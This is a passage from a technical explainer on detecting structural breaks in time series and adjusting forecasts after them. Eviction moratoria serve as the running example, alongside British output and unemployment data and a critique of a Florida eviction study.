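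The Bai–Perron method looks for several breaks at once. For a given number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimise the total squared error when each segment has its own coefficients. There are about 16 million ways to place five breaks in a series of 75 months, but the series contains only 2,850 different unbroken segments. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) describes an algorithm that calculates the error for each segment once, then builds longer solutions from shorter ones. To divide the first 50 months with two breaks, for example, the algorithm tries each possible starting date for the final segment and combines that segment with the best one-break division of the months before it.

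Adding a break never makes the fit worse, so the analyst needs a test or a penalty to decide when to stop. The method also requires a minimum segment length so that it doesn't treat every unusual month as a separate regime.

Casini and Perron explain that the confidence interval for an estimated break date depends on the size of the change and on the data close to it. Another twenty years of earlier data would therefore do little to help date a break in 2020. In a standard approximation for a shift in the average, the 95 percent interval extends about 11 × (noise / shift)² months on either side of the estimate. That is a small fraction of a month for the drop of 500 and eleven months for the drop of 50. These intervals tend to be too narrow when breaks are small. The alternative method with the most accurate coverage sometimes produces an interval as long as the whole series.

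Step-indicator saturation starts from the opposite direction, with a possible break at every observation. *Detecting Location Shifts during Model Selection by Step-Indicator Saturation* (2015) introduced the method. The analyst creates one indicator per month, equal to 1 up to that month and 0 afterwards. A model cannot include as many indicators as there are observations, so in the simplest version the computer proceeds in three stages:

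1. It adds the indicators for the first half of the series and records the statistically significant ones.
2. It replaces them with the indicators for the second half and again records the significant ones.
3. It puts all the recorded indicators into one model and keeps those that are still significant.

In one illustration, the average shifted by ten standard deviations in the last quarter of 100 observations. The first stage kept a step at the middle of the series, the closest available point to the true date. The second stage found the right date, and the third discarded the step at the middle.

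Testing so many indicators risks detecting breaks that never happened, but a strict significance level controls that risk. With 100 observations and a 1 percent level, the test should retain one false step on average. In 1,000 simulated series without any break, it retained 1.3 percent of the indicators.

Small breaks are harder to detect with this method too. While all the neighbouring indicators are in the model, each coefficient effectively compares just two adjacent months. A shift then has to be 3.8 times the noise, or 190 filings in the invented court, to have an even chance of being significant at the 1 percent level. Practical software therefore removes the weakest indicators gradually and tries many blocks, so that the remaining steps are estimated from longer stretches of data.

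The analyst does not have to specify the number of breaks or a minimum length, and the method can find shifts near the end of the series. But finding them may not improve forecasts. Castle and colleagues found that adding such indicators for the 2020 lockdowns improved a model's fit to UK output but worsened its forecasts.

### Watching for a break as data arrive

*Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) describes two weaknesses of using tests designed for a finished series in real time. The tests usually exclude the last 5 to 15 percent of the sample, so they cannot find a break in roughly the last four to eleven months of a six-year monthly series. They are also not designed for repeated use. If an analyst ran a test at the 5 percent significance level on fresh data every month, the chance of at least one false alarm within a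 year would be 46 percent.

Cumulative-sum monitoring, or CUSUM, avoids both problems by adding up small deviations over time. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. To watch for a drop in the invented court, the analyst updates one number each month:

new total = the larger of 0 and [old total + (1,000 − filings) − 25]

An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold, say 250. The 25 deducted each month is half of the smallest drop the analyst wants to catch quickly, and it keeps pulling the total back towards zero as long as filings average 1,000. After a drop of 50, the total rises by an average of 25 a month and takes about ten months to reach 250. After a drop of 500, it rises by about 475 in the first month, which is enough to set off the alarm.

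*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives exact averages for this design when the analyst also keeps a second total to watch for rises. On average, a false alarm occurs once every 465 months, and detecting a shift of 50 takes 10.4 months. A simpler rule, which signals only when a single month falls below 850 or above 1,150, gives a false alarm every 370 months on average and takes an average of 44 months to detect the same shift. Both rules detect the drop of 500 immediately.

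With a lower threshold, a forecaster detects a break earlier but gets more false alarms. The next table applies the thresholds and approximation from *Statistical Process Control*, a university course by Bourazas (2026), to an analyst who watches only for drops.

| Average months between false alarms | Threshold (filings) | Months to detect a drop of 50 | Months to detect a drop of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
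| 50 | 111 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 142 | 6.1 | 1 |
| 200 | 175 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 500 | 219 | 9.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 254 | 10.5 | 1 |

Making false alarms twenty times rarer roughly doubles the delay in detecting the small drop but does not lengthen it for the large one. A different method would not remove this trade-off. Bourazas cites a proof that, for independent noise and a given rate of false alarms, no other method detects a shift of the chosen size faster on average.

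The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on how many series the analyst follows. One every 465 months seems negligible for a single court, but an analyst monitoring 100 courts at that rate would get one about every five months.

These figures apply only when the noise in one month is uncorrelated with the noise in the next. With a correlation of 0.5, a chart designed to give one false alarm every 200 periods gives one every 38. Forecasters usually correct for this by fitting a time-series model and adding up its one-step forecast errors instead of the raw deviations. Seasonal patterns need similar treatment, or a normal seasonal low would look like the start of a break.

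The remedy can make small breaks much harder to detect. In the autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8, a lasting drop of 50 produces a forecast error of 50 in the first month but only 10 in each later month, because the later forecasts already include most of the drop. If the monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 50 and the threshold is 250, the same approximation gives an average delay of about sixteen years before the alarm. A drop of 500 would still cause an alarm in its first month.

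After a CUSUM alarm, the analyst can estimate that the break began in the month after the running total was last zero. Eklund and colleagues caution that this date is imprecise. They also note that many different breaks can trigger an alarm, so it gives little information about what kind of change occurred.

### Bayesian change-point detection

A Bayesian method gives the probability that a break has occurred, rather than an alarm. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a version that keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of periods since the last change. When a new observation arrives, the method calculates how likely it was under each run length, using only the data since the change that run length implies. The probability rises for run lengths under which the observation was likely and falls for the others. Each period, a fixed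 share of the probability, called the hazard rate, moves to the possibility that a new run is starting.

The analyst has to choose the hazard rate. Suppose the court's analyst expects one break every 120 months, and expects the new average after a break to be around 1,000, with a standard deviation of 300. Before the filings for month 61 arrive, the probability that a new run starts that month is 1/120, or 0.8 percent. If 500 filings arrive, the probability rises to almost 100 percent. If 950 arrive, it falls to 0.2 percent, because 950 filings are more likely under the old average of 1,000 than under a new average that could be far from 1,000.

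If filings then keep averaging 950, it takes 16 months for a run that started in month 61 to become more probable than no change. It would take 13 months if the analyst had expected a break every 24 months. The hazard rate therefore works much like the CUSUM threshold, since a higher rate detects breaks sooner but also produces more false ones.

This simple model does not allow for outliers. If a burst pipe closed the court and only 500 cases came in that month, the model would assign just as high a probability to a new run having started, and that estimate would stay wrong until filings recovered.

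In the original paper, Adams and MacKay applied the method to coal-mine explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962, with an expected interval of 1,000 weeks between changes. They marked the introduction of the Coal Mines Regulations Act in 1887 on their chart. But the calculation uses only the dates of the explosions, so it can show when the accident rate probably changed but not whether the Act caused the change.

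### A test case from Florida

*The Eviction Cliff* (Lovell, Edwards and Daniels, 2025) looked for structural breaks in Florida's monthly eviction filings from January 2019 to March 2025. Filings averaged 10,766 a month before the pandemic, 6,551 during what the study treats as the moratorium period (March 2020 to June 2021), and 11,754 afterwards.

In the first of the study's two regressions, the researchers set the breakpoints at the policy dates, March 2020 and July 2021. In the second, software selected the best-fitting dates, July 2020 and January 2023. The first regression also gave a surprising estimate that filings were falling by 431 each month before the moratorium. That rate would have taken filings from about 12,500 in January 2019 to 6,900 in February 2020, though Lovell and colleagues call the decline modest.

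The study's averages rule out such a steep decline. The 95 percent interval for average monthly filings in the 14 months before the pandemic runs from 10,064 to 11,468, which implies that monthly filings had a standard deviation of about 1,216. A steady fall of 431 a month would have produced a standard deviation of about 1,800 even without noise. The steepest straight-line decline consistent with that interval is 291 a month.

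The slope is steep because the regression has terms for changes in slope but none for a change in level. Its fitted lines must join at each breakpoint, so they cannot drop vertically in March 2020. The line has to start falling long before then to reach the low figures of the moratorium.

An artificial series confirms this. Suppose filings had been 10,766 in every month before March 2020, 6,551 in every month of the moratorium and 11,754 in every month after it. This series has no trend within any of the three periods, but joined lines fitted to it give almost the same coefficients as in the study.

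| Coefficient | Florida study | Artificial series |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 12,527 | 12,474 |
| Monthly slope before March 2020 | −431 | −394 |
| Change in slope, March 2020 | +622 | +594 |
| Change in slope, July 2021 | −99 | −146 |

Every difference is smaller than the study's standard error for that coefficient. The decline of 431 a month is therefore almost certainly a product of the model, and a forecaster should not use it as the trend that the moratorium interrupted.

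The same restriction explains only part of the mismatch in dates. In the second regression, the fitted line falls by 365 a month until July 2020, rises by 246 a month until January 2023, and then declines slightly. Its two joints therefore mark changes in direction, not jumps in level. With only two joints, the line could not fit both a sudden drop in March 2020 and the later recovery.

However, the best joints for the artificial series would be June and July 2021, because two joints a month apart can imitate the jump at the end of the moratorium. The computer chose other dates for the real data, which suggests that filings recovered gradually. The interval around the average for the moratorium months also supports this, because it implies a standard deviation of about 2,900 filings, more than twice the earlier figure. Filings in three Florida cities were relatively high in late 2020 despite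 the CDC order, which is further evidence of a gradual recovery.

A better regression would let both the level and the slope change at each break, and would include the seasonal pattern. The Bai–Perron method can estimate a separate line for each period, although Estima, a statistical software company, points out that the method cannot handle lines that must join. Even a better model would have only 14 months of pre-pandemic data, too few to separate a trend from the seasonal pattern.

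### What a policy date can and cannot settle

An analyst who knows the policy date doesn't have to search for the date of the break. In the invented court, knowing it cuts the time needed to detect a drop of 50 from about eleven months to five. The policy date also suggests a possible cause, which a break test alone can't do.

But people may change their behaviour before or after a rule takes effect. Landlords may act in advance, and courts may close before the rule starts or change how they apply it. Even the official date may be debatable. The Florida study dates the end of the moratorium to June 2021, but the Supreme Court did not strike down the CDC order until late August.

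Using the wrong date distorts the estimated effect. If filings fall by 500 two months after a policy begins, an analyst who compares the policy's first twelve months with the earlier average will estimate a fall of only 417. It is sensible to test the policy date first, then estimate a date from the data and compare the two. When they differ, as in Florida, the analyst should check the shape of the model before concluding that the policy had a delayed effect.

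No test can establish whether a new break will last. A permanent drop and a sixteen-month drop produce identical data for the first sixteen months, so they produce the same F statistic and CUSUM over that period. Step-indicator saturation distinguishes a temporary shift from a permanent one only by a second step, which it cannot detect until filings have recovered.

The Bayesian method gives a probability that the new level will last, but that number comes from the analyst's assumption about how often breaks occur. If the analyst assumes an average of 120 months between breaks, the method gives a run a 90 percent chance of lasting another year, even if the moratorium is due to expire in six weeks. The method also treats the level of each new run as unrelated to earlier levels, so it gives no extra weight to a return to 1,000 filings. To judge how long the drop will last, the analyst needs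 information from outside the series, starting with the moratorium's expiry date.

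## How should a forecast be adjusted after a break?

Just after a break, most of the available data reflect the old level of the outcome, and the few observations at the new level are noisy. The usual remedies differ mainly in how much they rely on the old data and how much on the new. The best choice depends on the size of the break relative to the noise and on whether the analyst knows when the break happened.

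### Bias against noise

In the invented court with the flat caseload, filings vary independently from month to month around a known mean of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Analysts often score forecasts by their mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, which counts both bias and random scatter. While nothing changes, a forecast of 1,000 has a mean squared error of 50², or 2,500. If the mean then shifts by d filings, the scores are:

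old mean: 2,500 + d²

last observation: 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000

The last observation has a mean squared error of 5,000 because it and the outcome each contain a different month's noise. It is more accurate than the old mean only if the shift exceeds 50 filings, one standard deviation of the noise. The next table adds a third forecast, the simple average of the two, and assumes the last observation already comes from the new level.

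| Shift in the mean | Old mean | Last observation | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 3,125 |
| 25 | 3,125 | 5,000 | 3,281 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,750 |
| 100 | 12,500 | 5,000 | 5,625 |
| 500 | 252,500 | 5,000 | 65,625 |

At a shift of 50, the average is more accurate than either of its components, because it halves the bias of one and the extra noise of the other. Averaging therefore suits an analyst who suspects a modest break. It is a poor choice after a drop of 500, because it still leaves half of a very large bias.

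### Intercept correction and differencing

With intercept correction, the analyst adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. Economic forecasters have long made these adjustments by judgement and call them "add factors". In the autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8, next month's filings equal 200 plus 0.8 times this month's. When the true mean falls to 500, the model forecasts 1,000 cases for the first month but 900 arrive, so the error is −100. The model's next forecast is 920. Adding −100 gives 820, which is exactly right if there is no noise.

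For longer horizons, the analyst should correct the constant in the equation, not just the forecasts it produces. Lowering the constant from 200 to 100 moves the equilibrium mean from 1,000 to 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500, so the forecasts converge to the new level. If the analyst only subtracts 100 from each forecast, the prediction for twelve months ahead would still be 866 even after filings have settled at 500.

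Differencing the fitted model removes the constant, and the old mean with it. The equation then describes changes:

forecast for next month = latest value + 0.8 × latest change

After the fall from 1,000 to 900, this gives 900 − 80 = 820, the same forecast as intercept correction. Castle and colleagues keep the coefficient they estimated from the original model and difference the equation only when they forecast. This keeps the month-to-month dynamics estimated from the old data and discards only the old level.

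Both methods carry the latest month's noise into the forecast. When there has been no break, this doubles the error variance one month ahead and increases it much more at longer horizons. Suppose filings rise by chance from 1,000 to 1,050. The original model forecasts 1,040 for the next month and then a return to 1,000. The differenced model forecasts 1,090 and a continued rise towards 1,250. Correcting by the average of the last four errors reduces the effect of noise, but the forecast then takes four months to adjust fully to a real break.

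An outlier causes a similar problem. If a burst pipe cuts one month's filings to 500, an analyst who corrects a constant forecast of 1,000 by the full error will predict 500 for the next month, when filings are back to normal. Late data entry can have the same effect, because the low figure will later be revised up. Castle and Clements, in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, derive the biases and error variances of a class of robust methods under location shifts, measurement errors and one-off impulses.

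### British output and unemployment after 2008

When tested on two British series around the 2008–2009 recession, these methods helped with only one. The models for GDP growth used data from 1958 to 2007 and were tested on one-quarter-ahead forecasts from the start of 2008 to the second quarter of 2011. Ordinary autoregressions, with one variable or several, had fitted the earlier data most closely but made large errors when output collapsed. With intercept correction or differencing, there was no significant forecast failure, but the prediction intervals were wider.

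The version with several variables, a vector autoregression, gave some of the worst forecasts, but the same estimated coefficients in differenced form gave some of the best. Methods that kept these coefficients also tended to beat a random walk, which ignores them. A pooled forecast of the robust methods never ranked first or second.

The unemployment models used annual data from 1865 to 2008 to forecast 2009 to 2014. No method failed, but the robust methods did not improve the forecasts, and in 2010 the differenced and corrected forecasts were worse than the originals. Output had fallen by 6 percent, yet unemployment rose only from 5.5 to 8 percent. In the early 1990s, a 2 percent fall in output had raised it from 7 to 10 percent.

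The more successful unemployment model used the long-term interest rate, adjusted for inflation, minus the growth rate of output as its explanatory variable. The Bank of England cut its rate to 0.5 percent and bought bonds to push down long-term rates, so the fall in interest rates largely offset the fall in growth. A model that used only growth predicted a large rise in unemployment that did not happen. The better model already included a variable through which the policy worked, so the analyst did not need to correct its forecast. A ban on eviction filings blocks the outcome directly, so a model of filings has no comparable variable that would capture the ban's effect.

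In two earlier periods when the level of unemployment did shift, 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, robust methods beat the ordinary models. These are small tests, with 14 forecasts for output and six for each unemployment period. The output forecasts also used figures published in mid-2011, some of which forecasters would not have had at the time. But the results are consistent with the arithmetic for the invented court, where robust methods help after a large shift and add noise when there is no shift.

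### How much of the past to use

Another remedy is to fit the model to a shorter estimation window. Including a few observations from before the break can improve the forecast, although the obvious choice is to use only data from after it. Suppose the flat court has three months of data at its new level, and the analyst forecasts with the average of those three months and some number of earlier ones. Adding old months biases the average but makes it less noisy. The table gives the mean squared error.

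| Old months included | Shift of 25 | Shift of 50 | Shift of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| 1 | 3,164 | 3,281 | 18,750 |
| 6 | 3,056 | 3,889 | 113,889 |
| 60 | 3,107 | 4,807 | 229,297 |

With n months of new data, the first old month helps only if

shift < noise × √((n + 1) / n)

With three months of new data, the limit is about 58 filings, and it falls towards 50 as more data accumulate. Analysts should therefore not mix data from before and during a moratorium that halves filings. The argument for keeping old data applies to small breaks, which are also the ones analysts are least sure about.

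Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derive the same trade-off for regressions with explanatory variables. Data from before the break are more useful when the break is small or recent, or when the noise was lower before it than after. For autoregressions, the best window also depends on whether the break made the series more or less persistent, according to *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*.

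Pesaran and Timmermann then compare five practical procedures:

1. Estimate the date of the break and use only later data.
2. Estimate the size of the break as well, and calculate how many older observations to add.
3. Reserve the latest part of the data, try every possible starting date for the window, and keep the one that forecasts the reserved part best.
4. Forecast from every starting date and average the results, giving more weight to windows that did well on the reserved data.
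5. Average the forecasts from all windows with equal weights.

The second procedure applies the theory most directly, but it usually did slightly worse than the first in experiments with 5,000 simulated series each. It needs accurate estimates of the break's date and size, which a short record after the break can't provide. In one experiment with a small break after observation 25 of 100, the average estimated date was observation 16. Even for a large break after observation 75, the average estimate was observation 62.

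Estimating the date of the break improved the forecasts when the break was large, but when it was small, it was generally better to leave the date open and use the third or fifth procedure. If there was no break, using the full history was best, though the third and fifth procedures raised the mean squared error by only two or three percent. A moratorium is easier to handle than any of these cases because the analyst can read the date in the law and the drop is usually many times larger than the noise. The first procedure is therefore the natural choice for a moratorium.

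Exponential smoothing gradually reduces the weight of old data instead of cutting them off. In the flat court, a weight of 30 percent on each new month raises the mean squared error in stable times from 2,500 to 2,941, while a weight of 10 percent raises it only to 2,632. But six months after a drop of 500, the forecast is still 59 too high with the 30 percent weight and 266 too high with the 10 percent weight.

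### Waiting for an alarm or always being cautious

An analyst unsure whether a break will come can monitor the series and change the model after an alarm, or use a robust method all the time. Eklund and colleagues compared these strategies. Under monitoring, the forecaster uses the full history until a cumulative-sum test signals a break, and then waits five periods. Over the next 20 or 60 periods, the forecaster gradually shifts weight from the full-history model to one fitted only to data since the alarm.

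The table shows some of their results for an autoregression whose constant changes ten periods into a 50-period test. Each figure is the root mean squared error divided by that of a model fitted to the full history, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | No break | Constant rises from −1.2 to 0 | Constant rises from −1.2 to 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 20-period transition | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
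| Last 20 observations | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Last 60 observations | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Exponential weights, 5% | 1.04 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Exponential weights, average of 10%, 20% and 30% | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Monitoring did not reduce accuracy when there was no break, but it captured only part of the available gain. The methods that adapted fastest were the most accurate after the largest break and the least accurate without one. Averaging over all windows barely reduced accuracy without a break and achieved about two-thirds of the best method's gain after either break.

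Eklund and colleagues also tested the methods on real quarterly data. Of the 94 British series, 33 had identifiable breaks. Averaging over windows cut the typical error by 8 percent in 1992–1999 and 10 percent in 2000–2008, while monitoring cut it by 2 to 3 percent. Only six of the 97 American series had identifiable breaks. In the American data, averaging raised the error by 3 percent in the first of three periods and lowered it by 1 and 5 percent in the other two. The heavier exponential weights made the average forecast worse in both countries and in every period.

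These results support averaging over windows when breaks are possible but their dates are unknown. They are weaker evidence against reacting to a known policy. Monitoring did poorly partly because the alarm comes late and the forecaster treats its date as the date of the break. A government announces a moratorium, so the forecaster doesn't have to detect it. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* reports that timing also matters for random walk forecasts, which reduce accuracy when there is no break but improve it just after one.

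### A better fit can give a worse forecast

An analyst can also keep all the old data at full weight and use indicator variables to model the break. This usually improves the model's fit, but it doesn't always improve the forecasts. For example, Castle and colleagues found that adding lockdown indicators to an autoregression of British output made its forecasts worse.

The dates of the indicators help to explain why. The model had separate indicators for April, October and December 2020, and step indicators that ended in February, May, July and October. After October no step was active, and the December indicator absorbed that month entirely. The constant the analyst carried into 2021 therefore came from November 2020 alone, when England was in its second lockdown. The plain autoregression was not pulled strongly towards any fixed level.

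Castle and colleagues mention overfitting and bad luck as possible explanations, but they mainly investigate whether a step indicator can describe the wrong kind of change. In the invented autoregression, the mean is 200 / (1 − 0.8) = 1,000. It falls to 500 if the constant drops to 100, or if the coefficient drops to 0.6, since 200 / (1 − 0.6) = 500. A step indicator changes only the constant. If the coefficient changed instead, the model with a step has roughly the right mean but the wrong speed of adjustment, so its forecasts are less accurate when the series is far from its equilibrium.

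In their remedy, they first search for step indicators at a strict significance level. They then multiply each step they found by the previous period's value, add these interaction terms to the model, and keep the significant ones. An interaction term lets the coefficient on that value differ before and after the break.

They tested this on 10,000 simulated series of 45 observations, with a temporary break from observation 31 to 40. The table gives the root mean squared error of forecasts one period ahead for two of their experiments. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so even a perfect model would have an error of about 1.

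| Model | Coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | Constant falls from 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoregression | 2.45 | 1.81 |
| With step indicators | 3.45 | 1.15 |
| With steps and interactions | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Plain autoregression, differenced to forecast | 1.37 | 1.37 |

Step indicators were best when the constant had changed and worst when the coefficient had. The interaction terms removed most of the extra error when the coefficient had changed, but made forecasts slightly less accurate when the constant had. Differencing did nearly as well or better without requiring the break to be identified, although this result is for forecasts one period ahead.

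The results on real data were mixed. In a model of British unemployment fitted to 1862–2009, step indicators only reduced the root mean squared error of later forecasts from 0.67 to 0.65 percentage points. Replacing the step that ended in 1974 with an interaction term cut the error to 0.40, which suggests that the dynamics of unemployment changed around the first oil crisis. In a model of wage growth, steps raised the error from 1.89 to 3.36 percentage points, and interactions brought it down only to 2.59, still higher than when the breaks were ignored.

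For British output, the interaction terms did not correct the forecasts at all. Castle and colleagues concluded that the dynamics had not changed, removed all the steps, and used indicators only for March and April 2020 or for March to May. They took these dates from a separate analysis of the pandemic and acknowledged that modelling often requires judgement. An analyst modelling a moratorium can similarly use the policy's dates and terms to decide where an indicator belongs.

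### Refitting the model once the policy is over

The suppressed months stay in the record after a moratorium ends, so an analyst who refits the model has to decide how to treat them. Suppose filings in the flat court average 1,000 for 60 months, 500 for the 16 months of the moratorium, and 1,000 again for the next 24. If the analyst treats all 100 months alike, the estimated mean is 920 and the estimated standard deviation is 190 instead of 50. The 95 percent interval for an ordinary month then runs from about 548 to 1,292, when it should run from 902 to 1,098. The model overshot during the moratorium, but after this refit it undershoots by an average of 80 filings a month, and its intervals are nearly four times as wide as they should be.

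Dropping the 16 months restores both numbers. In an autoregression with one lag, the analyst must also drop the first month after the moratorium, because the model predicts that month from a suppressed value. A model with more lags requires dropping more months. Keeping all these months but giving each its own indicator variable produces the same estimates of the other coefficients, because each indicator absorbs its month's whole error.

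If the analyst instead uses a single indicator for the whole moratorium, the 16 months still help to estimate the seasonal pattern and the effects of other variables, and the model also estimates how far filings fell. But this is appropriate only if the policy's effect was roughly constant. In the 31 American cities described earlier, filings were far lower in April 2020 than in the autumn. One indicator would fit neither period, so the analyst would need to use a separate one for each phase or drop the months.

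A third treatment keeps the unusual months but gives them less weight. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, developed it for vector autoregressions of the American economy, where the pandemic had caused enormous monthly swings. They multiply the model's usual shocks by a scale factor, which is 1 before March 2020 and is estimated separately for March, April and May. After each month's data are divided by that month's factor, the model can be estimated by ordinary regression.

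The most likely factors were about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May. Since a month's weight is one divided by the square of its factor, April counted about 1/4,900 as much as a normal month. The estimated dynamics were therefore very similar to those from a model that left out the three months. When Lenza and Primiceri included the months without adjustment, the model's responses to a shock became explosive.

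The two treatments differ more in the uncertainty of the forecasts. Lenza and Primiceri assumed that the excess in the scale factor would shrink by about 20 percent a month after May 2020. Shocks would then still be about six times their normal size in November 2020 and more than twice their normal size in May 2021. A forecaster who dropped the pandemic months would return to normal-sized shocks at once, which in their words "vastly underestimates uncertainty". The published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), concludes only that dropping the data may underestimate uncertainty.

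Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, defend the simpler approach. They published monthly forecasts of eleven American series from April 2020 to August 2021, using a model estimated only on data up to January 2020. From July 2020, the forecasts were about as accurate as the median forecast in a survey of professional forecasters. For later estimation, they recommend dropping only the data from March to June 2020. When they tried the variance scaling in their own model, the central forecasts were similar, but the intervals were unreasonably wide because the scale factor declined too slowly.

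The disagreement is mainly about how soon conditions return to normal. Schorfheide and Song could judge the intervals with hindsight, but in mid-2020 nobody knew how long the turbulence would last. While the turbulence lasts, scaling the variance is safer. Once the series has clearly settled, dropping the turbulent months is simpler and gives more useful intervals.

Dropping months from the estimation does not remove them from the starting point of a forecast. Schorfheide and Song left the pandemic months out of the estimation but still fed the latest figures into their model. In May 2020 it forecast that GDP would stay 15 to 20 percent below its pre-pandemic level until the end of 2021. GDP returned to that level within the period. The coefficients were sound for ordinary recessions, but they came from earlier data in which large shocks had faded slowly. Including the pandemic months in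 the estimation lowered the central forecast for late 2020 to more than 40 percent below the pre-pandemic level.

Variance scaling suits a moratorium less well than the economic turmoil of 2020. It models months with unusually large shocks in either direction, whereas a moratorium holds filings down month after month. Scaling would protect the coefficients, but the wider intervals would also allow for a surge far above 1,000 filings while the ban was in force. Dropping the suppressed months or using indicators for them is usually better.

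All of these treatments assume that the old process has returned. If it has not, the analyst should rely less on data from before the break. Hartwig, in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, notes that if the pandemic changed how shocks spread through the economy, forecasters should keep the pandemic data and give less weight to earlier data. The Eviction Lab made a related choice when it switched to a baseline from 2023 and 2024. In a city such as Houston, where eviction filings had settled well above their old level, an analyst who dropped only the moratorium months and kept the years before 2020 would forecast too few filings.

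## What happens to forecasts when the intervention ends?

The end of an intervention is a second structural break, in the opposite direction to the first. A model adapted to the suppressed figures now forecasts too few cases. If some of the suppressed cases return quickly, this undershoot can be larger than the original overshoot.

### The second break

In the invented court with the rising caseload, landlords would have filed 16,680 cases during the sixteen months of the moratorium had there been no moratorium. The moratorium halved that number, so 8,340 cases are missing. If a quarter of these were only postponed, and landlords file them evenly over the next twelve months, they add about 174 cases a month. The court would then receive about 1,259 filings in month 77 instead of 1,085.

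A trend fitted to the moratorium months predicts 543, less than half the actual number. The original trend, fitted to months 1 to 60, had overshot for sixteen months, but its prediction of 1,085 is only 14 percent too low.

Methods that adapt quickly also miss the start of the rebound. A random walk forecasts 540 cases for month 77, when 1,259 arrive. It then forecasts 1,259 for month 78, close to the actual 1,264. It fails again in month 89, when the postponed cases have run out, forecasting 1,314 cases when the court receives 1,145. A temporary ban can therefore cause three location shifts: the drop, the rebound and the return to normal. A seasonal naive forecast does worse, because it repeats the suppressed figures throughout the rebound and then repeats the rebound figures for a year after the rebound has ended.

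### Postponed and prevented cases

A moratorium postpones a case if the landlord files it after the ban ends. It prevents the case if the landlord never files, for example because the tenant finds work and pays the arrears. Any forecast of a surge depends on how many cases fall into each group:

filings after the ban = normal filings + (postponed share × suppressed cases) / months over which they return

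The table applies this to month 77 of the invented series.

| Postponed share | Cases return over 12 months | Cases return over 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,085 | 1,085 |
| 25% | 1,259 | 1,780 |
| 50% | 1,433 | 2,475 |
| 100% | 1,780 | 3,865 |

Every row starts from the same 8,340 missing cases, but the forecasts range from no surge to more than three times the normal caseload. The first month's data would not show which forecast is right. If the court received 1,780 cases that month, a quarter of the missing cases might be returning within three months, or all of them might be returning over a year.

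Evidence on what share of evictions are only postponed has to come from what happens to tenants who fall behind on rent. Humphries, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market*, studied landlords' payment records from low-income neighbourhoods in several American cities. Half of the tenants fell a month behind at some point, and 39 percent of those tenants later repaid everything. But landlords typically waited through two or three months of missed rent before filing for eviction, so many tenants who could recover had already done so. The researchers estimate that only 15 percent of evicted tenants would have paid at least ten of the next twelve months' rent.

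They then simulated three policies: a $250 tax on each eviction filing, a delay in the court process, and short-term rental assistance. They set each policy to reduce evictions by 5 percent. Some tenants avoided eviction altogether, but most of those whose outcome changed were still evicted several months later.

These simulations suggest that a short delay mostly postpones cases. A sixteen-month ban gives tenants much more time to recover. In the model, the tenants least able to pay have a 96.4 percent chance each month of staying in that group, so about 56 percent would stay in it for all sixteen months. The others would leave it at least once, although some would return and many would still owe the arrears. The estimates come from 1,814 tenancies in the Chicago area between 2015 and 2019. In 2020 many people lost their jobs only temporarily and the government paid generous relief, so a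 larger share of tenants may have recovered than the model predicts.

### The surge predicted for autumn 2021

The US Supreme Court struck down the CDC's eviction moratorium on 26 August 2021. *Preliminary Analysis* (Haas, Rangel et al., 2021) estimated that landlords had filed at least 1.55 million fewer eviction cases than normal while the moratorium was in force. Landlords normally file about 308,000 cases a month. If filings had returned to that level and landlords had also filed a quarter of the missing cases over a year, the monthly total would have been about 10 percent above normal. If they had instead filed all the missing cases within four months, the monthly total would have been more than twice the normal level.

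Many people expected something closer to the second outcome. Before an earlier expiry date, the Aspen Institute had warned that nearly half of renters who were behind on rent expected to be evicted within two months. In a Census Bureau survey from late August, 3.5 million people who were behind on rent said they were at least somewhat likely to be evicted within two months. Reason's *The Eviction Tsunami That Wasn't* cites that figure and quotes Diane Yentel, president of the National Low Income Housing Coalition, who predicted "millions of people losing their homes this fall and winter".

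No such surge followed. Filings were about 49 percent of their historical average over the summer, and landlords filed 20.4 percent more cases in the three months after the ruling than in the three months before. The next table compares actual filings with two simple forecasts. In one, filings return immediately to the historical average, and in the other, they stay at 49 percent of it. The September figure comes from Reason's interview with Peter Hepburn of the Eviction Lab, the December 2021 figure from Hepburn, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Analysis*, and the 2022 figures from Vallejo, Haas and Hepburn (2023), in *Preliminary Analysis*. The set of tracked places grew slightly over this period.

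| Month | Filings, share of average | Ratio if forecast at the average | Ratio if forecast at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 51.5% | 1.94 | 0.95 |
| December 2021 | 64.6% | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| January 2022 | 76.4% | 1.31 | 0.64 |
| August 2022 | 109% | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| December 2022 | 116% | 0.86 | 0.42 |

A forecaster who ignored the end of the ban would have been almost exactly right for September 2021 and badly wrong a year later. The historical average became more accurate than that forecast around January 2022, roughly five months after the ruling. In the invented court, this change happens in a single month.

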